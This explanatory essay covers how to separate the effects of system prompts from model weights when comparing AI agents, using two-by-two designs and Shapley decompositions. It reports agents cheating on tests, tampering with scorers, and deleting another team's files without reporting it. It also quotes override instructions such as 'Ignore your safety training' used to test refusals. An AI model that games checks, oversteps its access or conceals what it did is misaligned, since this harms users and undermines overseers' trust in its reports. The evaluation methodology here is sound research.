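# Separating the Effects of System Prompts and Model Weights When Comparing AI Agents

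## What an agent consists of, and where its behaviour can come from

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Its behaviour depends on its instructions as well as on its model, and companies write different instructions for different agents. When one agent writes longer answers than another, deletes files without asking, or refuses a request that another carries out, people usually attribute the difference to the model, but the instructions may be the cause. To tell the two influences apart, we need an experiment, and designing it requires some knowledge of an agent's parts.

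An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model responds to any text it receives. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and retries. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls this program the harness and defines an agent as "a model plus a harness". The *system prompt* is the part of the scaffold that contains the developer's or operator's instructions, which are placed before the user's request and sent to the model with every call. A model's *native prompt* is the system prompt it normally has in a given product. An agent's *configuration* is everything that defines one running agent, from the model version to the smallest setting.

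### One request, step by step

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent, works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a programmer who types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" (the README is the file that introduces a software project).

That sentence is a small part of what reaches the model. Codex CLI first collects a block of instructions on how to work. These come from a file on the programmer's machine if the settings name one, and otherwise from text OpenAI wrote for that model. Next, it adds a list of tools, each with a name, description and parameters. It then adds messages containing the agent's permissions on the computer, any standing instructions from the programmer, the current folder and, last, the request.

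OpenAI's server arranges all this into one long text, starting with a system message that only the server controls, followed by the tools, the instructions, and then the messages. Messages also have roles that determine their priority, from system (highest) to developer, user, and finally the model's own earlier replies. The server's message and the Codex instructions together make up the system prompt, since both come before the request and are included in every call.

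Tool descriptions shape behaviour too. An agent without a web search tool cannot search the web, whatever its weights, and the wording of a tool's description affects when and how the model uses it. A developer can therefore move an instruction from the system prompt into the tool descriptions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports such a move in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where guidance on tools used to appear in both places. An experimenter who deletes only the system prompt may leave many of the instructions in place.

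The server next converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that might follow, so two models given identical text assign different probabilities. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, two runs of the same configuration can differ by a single early word. The model computes each later token from text that includes that word, so the final outputs can be very different.

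Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the *reasoning effort* setting controls how much. Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels and defaults to the third, called "high", according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Barbaste and colleagues list seven levels for Codex, from "minimal" to "ultra". An agent that double-checks its work at one level may not do so at a lower one.

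In Bolin's example, the model's first output is a tool call, a request to run a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the programmer instead of another tool call. By the twentieth step, the model may be responding mostly to text added since the programmer pressed Enter, such as file contents, error messages and its own earlier reasoning. When this conversation history approaches its maximum length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and losing a detail in the process can change what the agent does next.

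Some behaviour comes from the scaffold's code rather than from any text. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, contains a check that rejects the model's final answer if the model has changed code files without producing fresh evidence that they work. This makes the agent look careful, but an observer would be wrong to credit the model. By contrast, the description of the editing tool in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, contains a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this. If a model in OpenCode always reads before editing, it is either responding to the warning or following a habit from training.

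### Why the same instruction has different force on different models

A system prompt is text that the model processes along with the rest of its input. Unlike a file permission, which the operating system enforces whatever a program tries to do, a system prompt has authority only to the extent that the model has been trained to prioritise text in that position.

Developers deliberately train models to do this. The mainstream method, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), is to train a model further on conflicting instructions in which the higher-ranking one wins. The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which writing the ranking into the prompt did little good when instructions conflicted. But training does not guarantee that models follow the ranking. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, cites a case in which models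 followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones.

The model must also work out which parts of its input are instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and which retrieves an email with a tool. Depending on the context, the same words in that email can be plain content or a directive to share the details. Two models can interpret the email differently, so that one follows the rule and the other breaks it.

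*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measures how much compliance with a system prompt can vary. Two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family received the same system prompt, which told them to answer only in French. The smaller, with about half a billion weights, stayed fully in French in 31% of samples; the larger, with about one and a half billion, did so in 84%. When the researchers artificially increased the attention the smaller model gives to the system prompt, its figure rose to 94% with the same instruction. In 32 longer conversations with a user who wrote in English, the larger model stayed in French throughout only 78% of them. Both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a leading model would presumably follow such a simple instruction nearly always. Subtler instructions, such as "be concise", leave more room for models to differ.

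A prompt always acts through the model's weights, so its effect can depend on which model receives it. The extent of this dependence is called *interaction*. Because of interaction, some differences between agents cannot be attributed to the model or the prompt alone.

### How much real prompts differ

Similar products can have system prompts of very different lengths. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) collected the system prompts of three coding agents in February 2026. Claude Code's had 1,490 lines and 78,000 characters, Codex CLI's had 298 lines and 22,000 characters, and Gemini CLI's had 245 lines and 27,000 characters. Claude Code's prompt was five or six times as long as the others in lines, but about three times as long in characters.

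Those figures are not fully comparable, because Mason's text for Claude Code includes the definitions of more than fifteen tools, whereas the Codex text is a plain instruction file and Codex sends its tool list separately. Tool descriptions can be much longer than the rest of the prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports 851 lines of them in that version, compared with 169 for the system prompt proper. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from pieces, and Mason switched on every optional feature, so the measured prompt was close to its maximum length.

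The Claude Code figure is also out of date. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of the agent's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Pi, a deliberately minimal open-source agent, has a system prompt of 30 to 40 lines. The length of system prompts varies at least as much among chat products. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) reports that the prompt for Fable 5 is around 25,000 words long and describes those for Grok and Qwen Plus as minimal. However, it relies on prompts that users have extracted from the products, and these may be incomplete or wrong.

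Two models running inside the same scaffold often get different prompts. OpenCode, for example, has nine base prompts and picks one by looking for strings such as "claude" or "gpt-" in the model's name. The default prompt requires answers of fewer than four lines, but the Claude version drops that limit. The GPT version bans emoji and em dashes, while the Claude version allows emoji if the user asks for them. Anyone who compared answer length across models in OpenCode would partly be measuring the effects of the prompts its developers chose for each model.

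Hermes makes a similar choice by model family. It gives GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models extra text urging them to use their tools, but never gives this text to Claude. In code comments, the developers cite failures they had observed in particular models. This is sensible engineering, but it hides differences that a comparison of models is meant to measure. If the extra text works, a model that would otherwise neglect its tools will look like one that uses them without being urged. Gemini CLI complicates comparisons further because it can route each request to a different Gemini model and also selects its instructions by model capability.

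Barbaste and colleagues found no explicit instruction to refuse harmful requests in any of the eleven agents' prompts. When one of these agents declines to help with an attack, the refusal is more likely to come from the model's training or any filters the provider runs on its servers than from its prompt.

### Which prompts outsiders can read

Outsiders can compare only the prompts that are available, and availability depends more on the product than on the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), a nonprofit's assessment of nine AI companies, credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing the system prompts of their deployed models. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Several of those seven nevertheless release an open-source coding agent.

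| Company | Prompt of the chat product | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes part | Claude Code: closed |
| OpenAI | Does not publish | Codex CLI: open |
| Google | Does not publish | Gemini CLI: open; its successor, Antigravity CLI: closed |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Publishes, last update November 2025 | Grok Build: open |
| Mistral | Does not publish | Mistral Vibe: open |
| Alibaba | Does not publish | Qwen Code: open |

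Even a published prompt may not be the one in use. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks system prompts, describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations and getting detailed rules that appear nowhere in the published prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement. SpaceXAI had not updated its public repository of Grok prompts for ten months as of September 2026, though it was still updating its other public code.

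An agent's prompt is not always as open or closed as its code. Mason extracted the prompt of Claude Code, which is closed source, from the package that users install. Codex CLI is open source, but it now fetches its instructions from OpenAI's servers while it runs, with a bundled copy as a fallback, so the text in the repository may differ from the text the model receives on a given day.

A model called directly through its programming interface (API) may also receive text that the developer didn't write. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date without a system prompt and received the correct answer, which a model cannot know from training. When he added a system prompt, the language of the reply changed, but it still gave the correct date. OpenAI was evidently inserting text ahead of whatever the developer supplied.

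### What a comparison of two products changes

When someone gives the same task to Claude Code and Codex CLI, the weights and the system prompt both differ, and usually the tools and default reasoning effort do too. Suppose Claude Code writes fewer comments. An older version of its system prompt included an instruction to write no comments by default, which Anthropic has replaced for newer models with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. The sparse comments could come from the old instruction, from Claude's training, or from a tendency in Claude to take such an instruction more literally than GPT would, and the finished code would look the same in each case.

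Comparing models within one product does not solve this. Bolin notes that changing the model in Codex CLI also changes the instructions, and Claude Code now sends its newer models a much shorter prompt than before. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to hold either the model or the prompt fixed while changing the other, for instance by running each model with the other's system prompt.

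## Stating the claim so that an experiment can test it

A claim that the prompt or the training explains a difference between two agents can be tested only if whoever makes it names the behaviour, the models and the prompts, and says in advance what result would prove it wrong. People often leave out these details and say only "it is the prompt" or "it is the training".

Let Y(m, p) be the rate of a behaviour when model m runs with system prompt p. Prompt a is model A's native prompt, and prompt b is model B's. If model A deletes files without asking in 40 out of 100 runs with prompt a, then Y(A, a) = 40%. Y(A, a) and Y(B, b) describe the agents as their developers ship them, while Y(A, b) and Y(B, a) describe combinations that an experimenter has to build. The tools, the reasoning effort and the rest of the configuration must stay the same in all four cases. Otherwise, differences between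 the rates may come from something other than the model or the prompt.

The rate also needs an exact definition, including its denominator. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models for cheating on a set of hacking exercises. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up about 15% of all attempts and 37.1% of all passes. Comparing one agent's share of attempts with another agent's share of passes would show a large difference even if the two agents behaved identically.

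The prompt's wording matters just as much. Kouremetis tried a short instruction to solve the exercise legitimately and not search the internet for the answer, then a harsher one that listed prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell, but it also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, so counting only web searches would have overstated the benefit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) varies how much the prompt reveals about an exploit planted in the task, which tests whether an instruction also prevents exploits it does not describe. "Telling the model not to cheat" could refer to any of these prompts, and a claim that holds for one may not hold for the others.

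### Four questions about one difference

The following rates are hypothetical.

| | Prompt a | Prompt b |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 15% |
| Model B | 20% | 10% |

They answer four separate questions, with all differences in percentage points.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the deployed products differ? | Y(A, a) − Y(B, b) | 30 |
| Do the models differ under a common prompt? | Y(A, p) − Y(B, p) | 20 with prompt a, 5 with prompt b |
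| Does the prompt change a given model? | Y(m, a) − Y(m, b) | 25 for model A, 10 for model B |
| Does the prompt's effect depend on the model? | [Y(A, a) − Y(A, b)] − [Y(B, a) − Y(B, b)] | 15 |

A customer choosing between two finished products needs only the 30-point gap, whatever its cause. A company that will write its own prompt should compare the models under a common prompt, preferably one close to its own, because the difference between the models here is four times as large with prompt a as with prompt b. A developer thinking of replacing agent A's prompt with prompt b needs the 25-point effect of that change. The 15-point interaction matters to anyone who wants to reuse a prompt on a new model, because it means that the prompt's effect on the old model is a poor guide to its effect on the new one.

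Running both models without a system prompt does not solve this problem, because an empty prompt is just another value of p. A model that behaves well without instructions may behave badly with the ones it receives in a product.

### What would refute each explanation

Taken strictly, "it is the prompt" means that the prompts produce the whole gap. The two models must then behave alike whenever they share a prompt, so Y(A, a) must equal Y(B, a) and Y(A, b) must equal Y(B, b). One clear difference under a shared prompt refutes the claim. The strict reading of "it is the training" is that the weights produce the whole gap. Each model's rate must then stay the same when its prompt changes, and one clear change in either model refutes the claim. A difference is clear if it exceeds the noise floor, which is the difference between repeated runs of the same configuration.

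Both strict claims fail in the example. With prompt a, model A has a rate of 40% and model B only 20%, so the prompts cannot be the whole explanation. Model A's rate drops from 40% to 15% when its prompt changes, so the weights cannot be the whole explanation either.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. If the shared prompt bans the behaviour outright, both models may avoid it completely, even though they would act very differently under looser instructions. Swapping two prompts that never mention a behaviour may also leave it unchanged. The eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied have no explicit instruction to refuse harmful requests, so swapping their prompts would probably change refusals very little, but that result would not rule out an effect from other prompts.

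People often mean a weaker claim, such as "most of the gap would disappear without A's prompt". An experiment can test this too, and in the example it is true, because only 5 of the 30 points remain when model A runs with prompt b. But "most of the gap would disappear without A's weights" is also true, because only 10 points remain when model B runs with prompt a. Changing the prompt removes 83% of the gap and changing the model removes 67%, which adds up to 150%. If one researcher ran the first experiment and another ran the second, both could report correct numbers and wrongly believe they disagreed.

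### Why the same gap yields different percentages

The natural way to divide the 30 points between prompt and model so that the parts add up is to turn agent A into agent B in two steps and record the change at each.

If the prompt changes first, the rate falls from 40% to 15%, and changing the model then lowers it to 10%. The prompt accounts for 25 points of the drop and the model for 5. If the model changes first, the rate falls from 40% to 20%, and changing the prompt then lowers it to 10%. The model now accounts for 20 points and the prompt for 10. The prompt's share of the drop is therefore 83% in the first order and 33% in the second, although both orders start and end with the same agents and use correct measurements.

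The disagreement comes from an interaction between the prompt and the model. Starting from agent B at 10%, giving it prompt a adds 10 points, and giving it A's weights adds 5. If the effects were additive, making both changes would add 15 points, but it adds 30. The extra 15 points appear only when model A and prompt a are together. Perhaps prompt a contains the line "work without waiting for confirmation" and model A follows it more literally than model B does. Either switching to model B or removing the line would reduce the harm, so there is no reason to attribute the extra 15 points to the prompt rather than the model, or the reverse. When we start from agent A, changing the prompt first assigns all of them to the prompt, and changing the model first assigns all of them to the model.

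One compromise is to average over both orders. This average is the *Shapley value*, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add over every order in which the members could join. For two causes there are two orders:

- Prompt: ½ × (25 + 10) = 17.5 points
- Model: ½ × (5 + 20) = 12.5 points

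In effect, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally. Another option is to leave the interaction as a separate item.

| Convention | Prompt | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt first | 25 (83%) | 5 (17%) | – |
| Change the model first | 10 (33%) | 20 (67%) | – |
| Shapley average | 17.5 (58%) | 12.5 (42%) | – |
| Separate interaction, starting from agent B | 10 (33%) | 5 (17%) | 15 (50%) |

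All four rows describe the same data, so "the prompt explains 58% of the difference" is meaningless until the writer names the convention. The Shapley value has the advantage of treating both causes alike and always adding up to the total, but no single change to either agent produces a 17.5-point effect. Replacing prompt a with prompt b in agent A lowers the rate by 25 points, so 25 is the right number for a developer deciding whether to make that change.

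Demographers and economists have long dealt with this problem in the *Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*. Evelyn Kitagawa published a version for differences between two rates in 1955, and Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied the idea to wage gaps in 1973. Suppose men average 14 years of schooling and earn $3 an hour for each year, while women average 12 years and earn $2 for each. Men then earn $42 an hour and women $24, a gap of $18. The two extra years of schooling explain $6 of the gap at the men's rate of pay but $4 at the women's. Schooling corresponds to the prompt, and the rate of pay, which turns schooling into wages, corresponds to the model. Kitagawa's version averages the two groups' rates, which for two factors gives the same answer as the Shapley value.

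Economists comparing wages usually cannot observe what the same women would earn at the men's rate of pay, so they estimate it with a statistical model. An experimenter with access to both models and both prompts can run model A with prompt b instead of estimating the result.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the choice of measurement scale. If Y(A, b) were 20% instead of 15%, prompt a would double the rate in both models, from 20% to 40% in A and from 10% to 20% in B. There would then be no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio, but there would still be an interaction of 10 percentage points when it is measured as a difference. Percentage points are usually the better choice when each occurrence does about the same harm, because they track the number of extra occurrences.

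Some interactions reverse the direction of a prompt's effect. In Kouremetis's experiment, the rate of cheating across all 22 models fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with the harshest one, but in four models the instruction increased cheating. The experiment had 23 tasks, three prompts and 1,518 runs, or one run for each combination of model, task and prompt. Each model's rate under each prompt is therefore based on only 23 runs, and one extra case of cheating changes it by more than four percentage points. Some of the four reversals could be chance. The average fall is much better supported because it is based on about 500 runs per prompt.

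### Prompts that compensate for a model's habits

In an experiment, the researcher decides which model gets which prompt, but in a deployed product the developer decides, often after watching the model fail. The tool-use reminders that Hermes gives only to certain models are an example. The prompt then depends partly on the weights, and deployed agents can look more alike than their models are.

Suppose the behaviour is instead finishing a coding task without running the tests. With prompt b, which does not mention tests, model A skips them in 40% of runs and model B in 10%. The developer of agent A notices and changes prompt a to firmly instruct the model to run the tests, which lowers A's rate to 12%. Model B's rate with prompt a would be 4%. The deployed products now differ by only 2 points (12% against 10%), although the models differ by 30 points under prompt b and by 8 under prompt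 a. Someone who tested only the products would conclude that the two models were about equally careful.

The Shapley average assigns +19 points to the model and −17 to the prompt, which add up to the observed gap of 2 points. As shares of that gap, they are an absurd 950% and −850%. When two causes work against each other, reporting their effects in points is clearer.

Epidemiologists call a similar problem *confounding by indication*. If doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients, the patients who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if the drug works. A survey of deployed agents might likewise find that agents instructed to run tests run them less often than agents without the instruction. This could happen even if the instruction helps, because developers may have added it only where models were skipping tests. An experimenter avoids the problem by giving every prompt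 to every model, whether or not the model seems to need it.

A developer may also keep a compensating instruction after a newer model has lost the habit that prompted it, and the new model may then overcorrect. Anthropic cut a large part of Claude Code's prompt with no measurable loss on its coding tests, which suggests that much of the old text had stopped helping newer models to code.

### Prompts trained into the weights

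Developers can also transfer a prompt's effects into the model. The standard method is *context distillation*. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, one model serves as both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees the prompt. The student is trained to respond without the prompt as the teacher does with it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) credits the technique to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022).

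A newer version, which *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) introduces, has the student practise on its own writing. The student first answers a request x without the prompt c. The teacher, with c in view, then assigns a probability to each token that could have come next at every point in that answer. Finally, training changes the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. The quantity it minimises is

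average over requests of KL( student given x ‖ teacher given x and c ),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are identical. If A′ is the student after training, success means that Y(A′, no prompt) is close to Y(A, c).

The AI company Reflection used a related procedure for the safety training of its open-weight model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection first put its safety policy in a model's system prompt and collected several answers, with reasoning, to each request. A second model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained on the results without the policy in the system prompt. This is looser than strict context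 distillation because the training imitates selected and edited text instead of matching a teacher's probabilities.

Deleting Beam's system prompt would not undo this training. An experimenter who deleted the prompt and found the safety behaviour intact would attribute the behaviour to the weights. That would be correct for the agent as it now runs, even though part of the behaviour began as text in a system prompt. Researchers making claims about prompts and training should therefore specify whether they mean what causes the behaviour now or how it originated.

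A prompt can still affect whether a model follows a rule trained into its weights. Beam declined 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's conversational tests, though later reinforcement learning and a merger with a second model also affected this figure. Reflection repeated the tests with ten hostile instructions, such as "Ignore your safety training", in the system prompt or developer message. It reports that these instructions may reduce refusals more than giving the model web search does.

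If training has fully absorbed a prompt, restoring the prompt should change nothing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this in 14 combinations of models and tasks, including medical questions, simple games and mathematics. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often overturned answers that the model had got right without it. In others, the prompt made little difference or still helped, which suggests that the transfer was incomplete. They attribute the losses to the training objective, which compares the teacher only with the student that lacks the prompt and so doesn't constrain how the student behaves with it. When they added a penalty for differences between the student's answers with and without the prompt, restoring the prompt overturned fewer correct answers in 12 of the 14 combinations.

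The models tested had at most about eight billion weights, so the losses may differ in leading models. Still, the result complicates the two-by-two comparison. Suppose the developer of model A trained an early version of prompt a into its weights. Y(A, a) − Y(A, b) then measures only what prompt a adds to a model that has already learned much of it. The difference could be close to zero, or even have the opposite sign from the prompt's original effect, while the same prompt changes model B a great deal. The experimenter would correctly report a large interaction, but it would come from model A's training history.

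### What the Frontier Hazard Tracker compares

In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a build cache shared by several teams removed 9,100 MB of another team's working files and never reported it.

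The rates for the 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Whether these rates can be read as measurements of the models' weights depends on what text and tools each model received. Neither the tracker's front page nor Faisal's article specifies the system prompts or the scaffold.

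If Gray Swan ran every model in one scaffold with one prompt, the scores show how the models differ under a common prompt. If it ran each model in its developer's own agent, the scores show how deployed products differ, and the 62-point range combines the effects of weights, prompts and tools. Gray Swan may intend the common-prompt comparison, since the tracker lists results by model and Zico Kolter, a co-founder, told TechCrunch that users want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". But this evidence is inconclusive, because researchers who rank models sometimes test them inside products.

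*BAITBENCH* (2026), another test of cheating, ran seven leading models in their native scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) and judged 57.1% of runs to be cheating. The paper predicts that a model's tendency to cheat is independent of the scaffold, but acknowledges that its design makes differences between models hard to separate fully from differences between environments. An experiment could test this prediction by checking whether a model's cheating rate stays the same when it moves to another scaffold. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses a suitable design, running different pairings of model and scaffold on matched tasks. Even then, changing the whole scaffold changes the tools and memory along with the system prompt, so a difference between scaffolds would not by itself show that the prompt caused it.

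Under either reading, one score per model cannot show how much a prompt would change that model's cheating, or whether the change would be the same for every model. Other experiments give a rough idea of the size: a prompt stressing valid results reduced cheating by 6.2 points in *BAITBENCH*, and Kouremetis's harshest instruction reduced it by 24.5. The tracker's full range is much wider than both, so differences in prompts alone probably do not explain it, although a prompt can affect a single model more than it affects the average over many models. But a difference in prompts could easily produce the 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Sampling error is also considerable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same score as Fable, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

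The scores do count against one broad claim, that a company's general approach to training determines how much its agents cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, almost 55 percentage points less than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan would need to run both models with the same prompt and scaffold to find out how much of that difference comes from the weights. It would also need to repeat the test with a second prompt to find out whether the prompt matters more for one of them.

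## Matching configurations and measuring run-to-run variation

Before running two models with the same prompt and scaffold, an experimenter has to know what each model receives. Scaffolds, model files and providers all add text or settings of their own, so configurations that appear to match may differ. The experimenter also has to decide which behaviour to count and measure how much that count varies between runs of the same configuration.

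### Recording the configuration

A complete record of one configuration contains these items:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The dated model version that answered, not the product name |
| Assembled prompt | The full text of every call, including anything the scaffold adds during the run |
| Tool descriptions | Each tool's name, description and parameters |
| Rest of the scaffold | Version number, memory settings, retry rules |
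| Reasoning effort | The level, set explicitly |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how readily the software picks less probable tokens) and length limits |
| Provider | The company that served the model, and the build if it discloses one |
| Date | When each run started and ended |

The record should come from the run itself, because the plan for the run can be wrong. Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues (2026), in *SCARFBENCH*, tested five coding agents on 204 tasks that involve moving a business application from one Java framework to another. Their appendix lists the model declared in each agent's settings file next to the model that the launch script requested. These are the entries for one of the two sets of instructions they tried:

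| Agent | Declared model | Invoked model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) |
| Qwen CLI | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen3.5-397B |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI default |

The paper's leaderboard correctly names the models that Gemini CLI and Qwen CLI invoked, but anyone who reconstructed the experiment from the settings files would attribute a later model's results to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The launch script for Codex CLI requested no model, so Codex CLI used the account's default. The paper attributes these results to GPT-5.4, which is probably correct, but readers cannot confirm this from the scripts. If the default changed during the evaluation, which lasted about a month, the results would combine two models under one name. Logging the model name that the provider returns with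 each response would reveal such a change.

Pavuluri and colleagues gave every agent the same task instructions, although each agent still added its own system prompt and tools. When they replaced this single set of instructions with guides written for each pair of frameworks, the share of small applications that started successfully rose from 7% to 61% for Gemini CLI, but only from 24% to 28% for Claude Code. The gain was 50 percentage points larger for Gemini CLI, so the effect of the instructions depended on the agent. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so the experiment cannot show which of these made Gemini CLI so responsive.

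Product names cause a similar problem. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) reports that Claude's command-line agent declined 32% of one forum's challenges under the default name "opus" but 7–11% with a pinned version. It attributes the gap mostly to the scaffold and system prompt.

Default settings also belong in the record. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six coding agents on open-weight models without specifying a reasoning effort, which selected the highest level for the two GLM models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to the third of its five levels. Comparing either GLM model with Claude Opus 5 at default effort would therefore compare one model's maximum with the other's middle setting.

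Experimenters can't control every part of a configuration. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names, but the companies hosting the models chose which build to run and could change the build or the routing at any time. If all of model A's runs take place on Monday and all of model B's on Tuesday, a change on Monday night will look like a difference between the models. Running the configurations in random order over the same period spreads any such change across all of them.

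### When "no system prompt" is not empty

Researchers often describe a model as running "without a system prompt" when they have simply not supplied one. The model may receive one anyway.

With open-weight models, the text can come from the *chat template*, a short program distributed with the model that converts a list of messages into the single text the model reads. If the list contains no system message, the template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models inserts one: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes such defaults as common and notes that Qwen3 has none, which Qwen's documentation confirms. A comparison of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 "without system prompts" therefore gives a system prompt only to Qwen2.5. Similarly, deleting a longer system prompt from Qwen2.5 replaces it with the default.

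The default is only two sentences long and may have little effect on most behaviour, but it would matter a great deal in a study of how models describe themselves. Templates also control reasoning. Qwen3's template can insert an empty reasoning block so that the model skips reasoning, while the template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, opens a reasoning block in every reply. An experimenter with the model's files can check all of this before the first run by printing the finished text.

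The provider of a closed model can add text to the prompt on its own servers, where the experimenter cannot see it. One sign of this was that GPT-5 could state the current date. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) also reproduces a longer text that another user extracted from the model. The text sets the desired verbosity to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 but gives priority to any developer instructions about length. Willison could not confirm the text, but when he asked GPT-5 for its verbosity setting, it answered "about 3/10". If the text is genuine, anyone who measured how concise GPT-5 was "by default" in August 2025 was partly measuring the effect of an instruction from OpenAI.

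Scaffolds can also add instructions after the run has started. Willison (2026) reports that version 0.128.0 of Codex CLI introduced a command that keeps the agent working towards a goal, mainly by injecting one of two prompts at the end of a turn. A log of only the first call would not include these prompts. The experimenter can capture everything the scaffold sends by recording every request to the provider, but not what the provider adds afterwards. If the experimenter gives a closed model no system prompt, the accurate description is therefore "no system prompt from the developer".

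### Unequal prompts in a test of political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares six models that ran with different prompts. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair come from opposing political positions. For example, one asks for help making the case for Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful and well argued.

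| Model | System prompt | Reasoning setting | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Lowest | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | On | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude.ai's | Off | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude.ai's | Off | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | Low | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | Not specified | 66% |

The Claude.ai prompt had just gained instructions to be politically even-handed, so both Claude models were instructed to do what the test measures. GPT-5 ran without a system prompt from its developer. The gap of five or six points between the Claude models and GPT-5 therefore doesn't show how the models differ under the same prompt. It doesn't show how the products differ either, because people who use GPT-5 in ChatGPT get OpenAI's system prompt. The instructions might account for the whole gap. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change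 even-handedness, and says it included them where they were publicly available.

Other rows are harder to explain by prompts alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with no prompt, so a model can do well on this test without written instructions. Llama 4 had a prompt and still scored 28 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5, though a different prompt might have narrowed that gap. Running all six models with no prompt and then with the Claude.ai prompt would show how much of each gap remains. Outsiders could do this because Anthropic has published the requests and the grading instructions. Anthropic also varied the reasoning setting for its own models and found no significant improvement with reasoning on.

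### Counting actions instead of tool calls

Scaffolds offer different tools for the same job. An agent can change a file with a dedicated editing tool, a shell command or a short Python script, so a count of calls to the editing tool will miss edits made in the other two ways.

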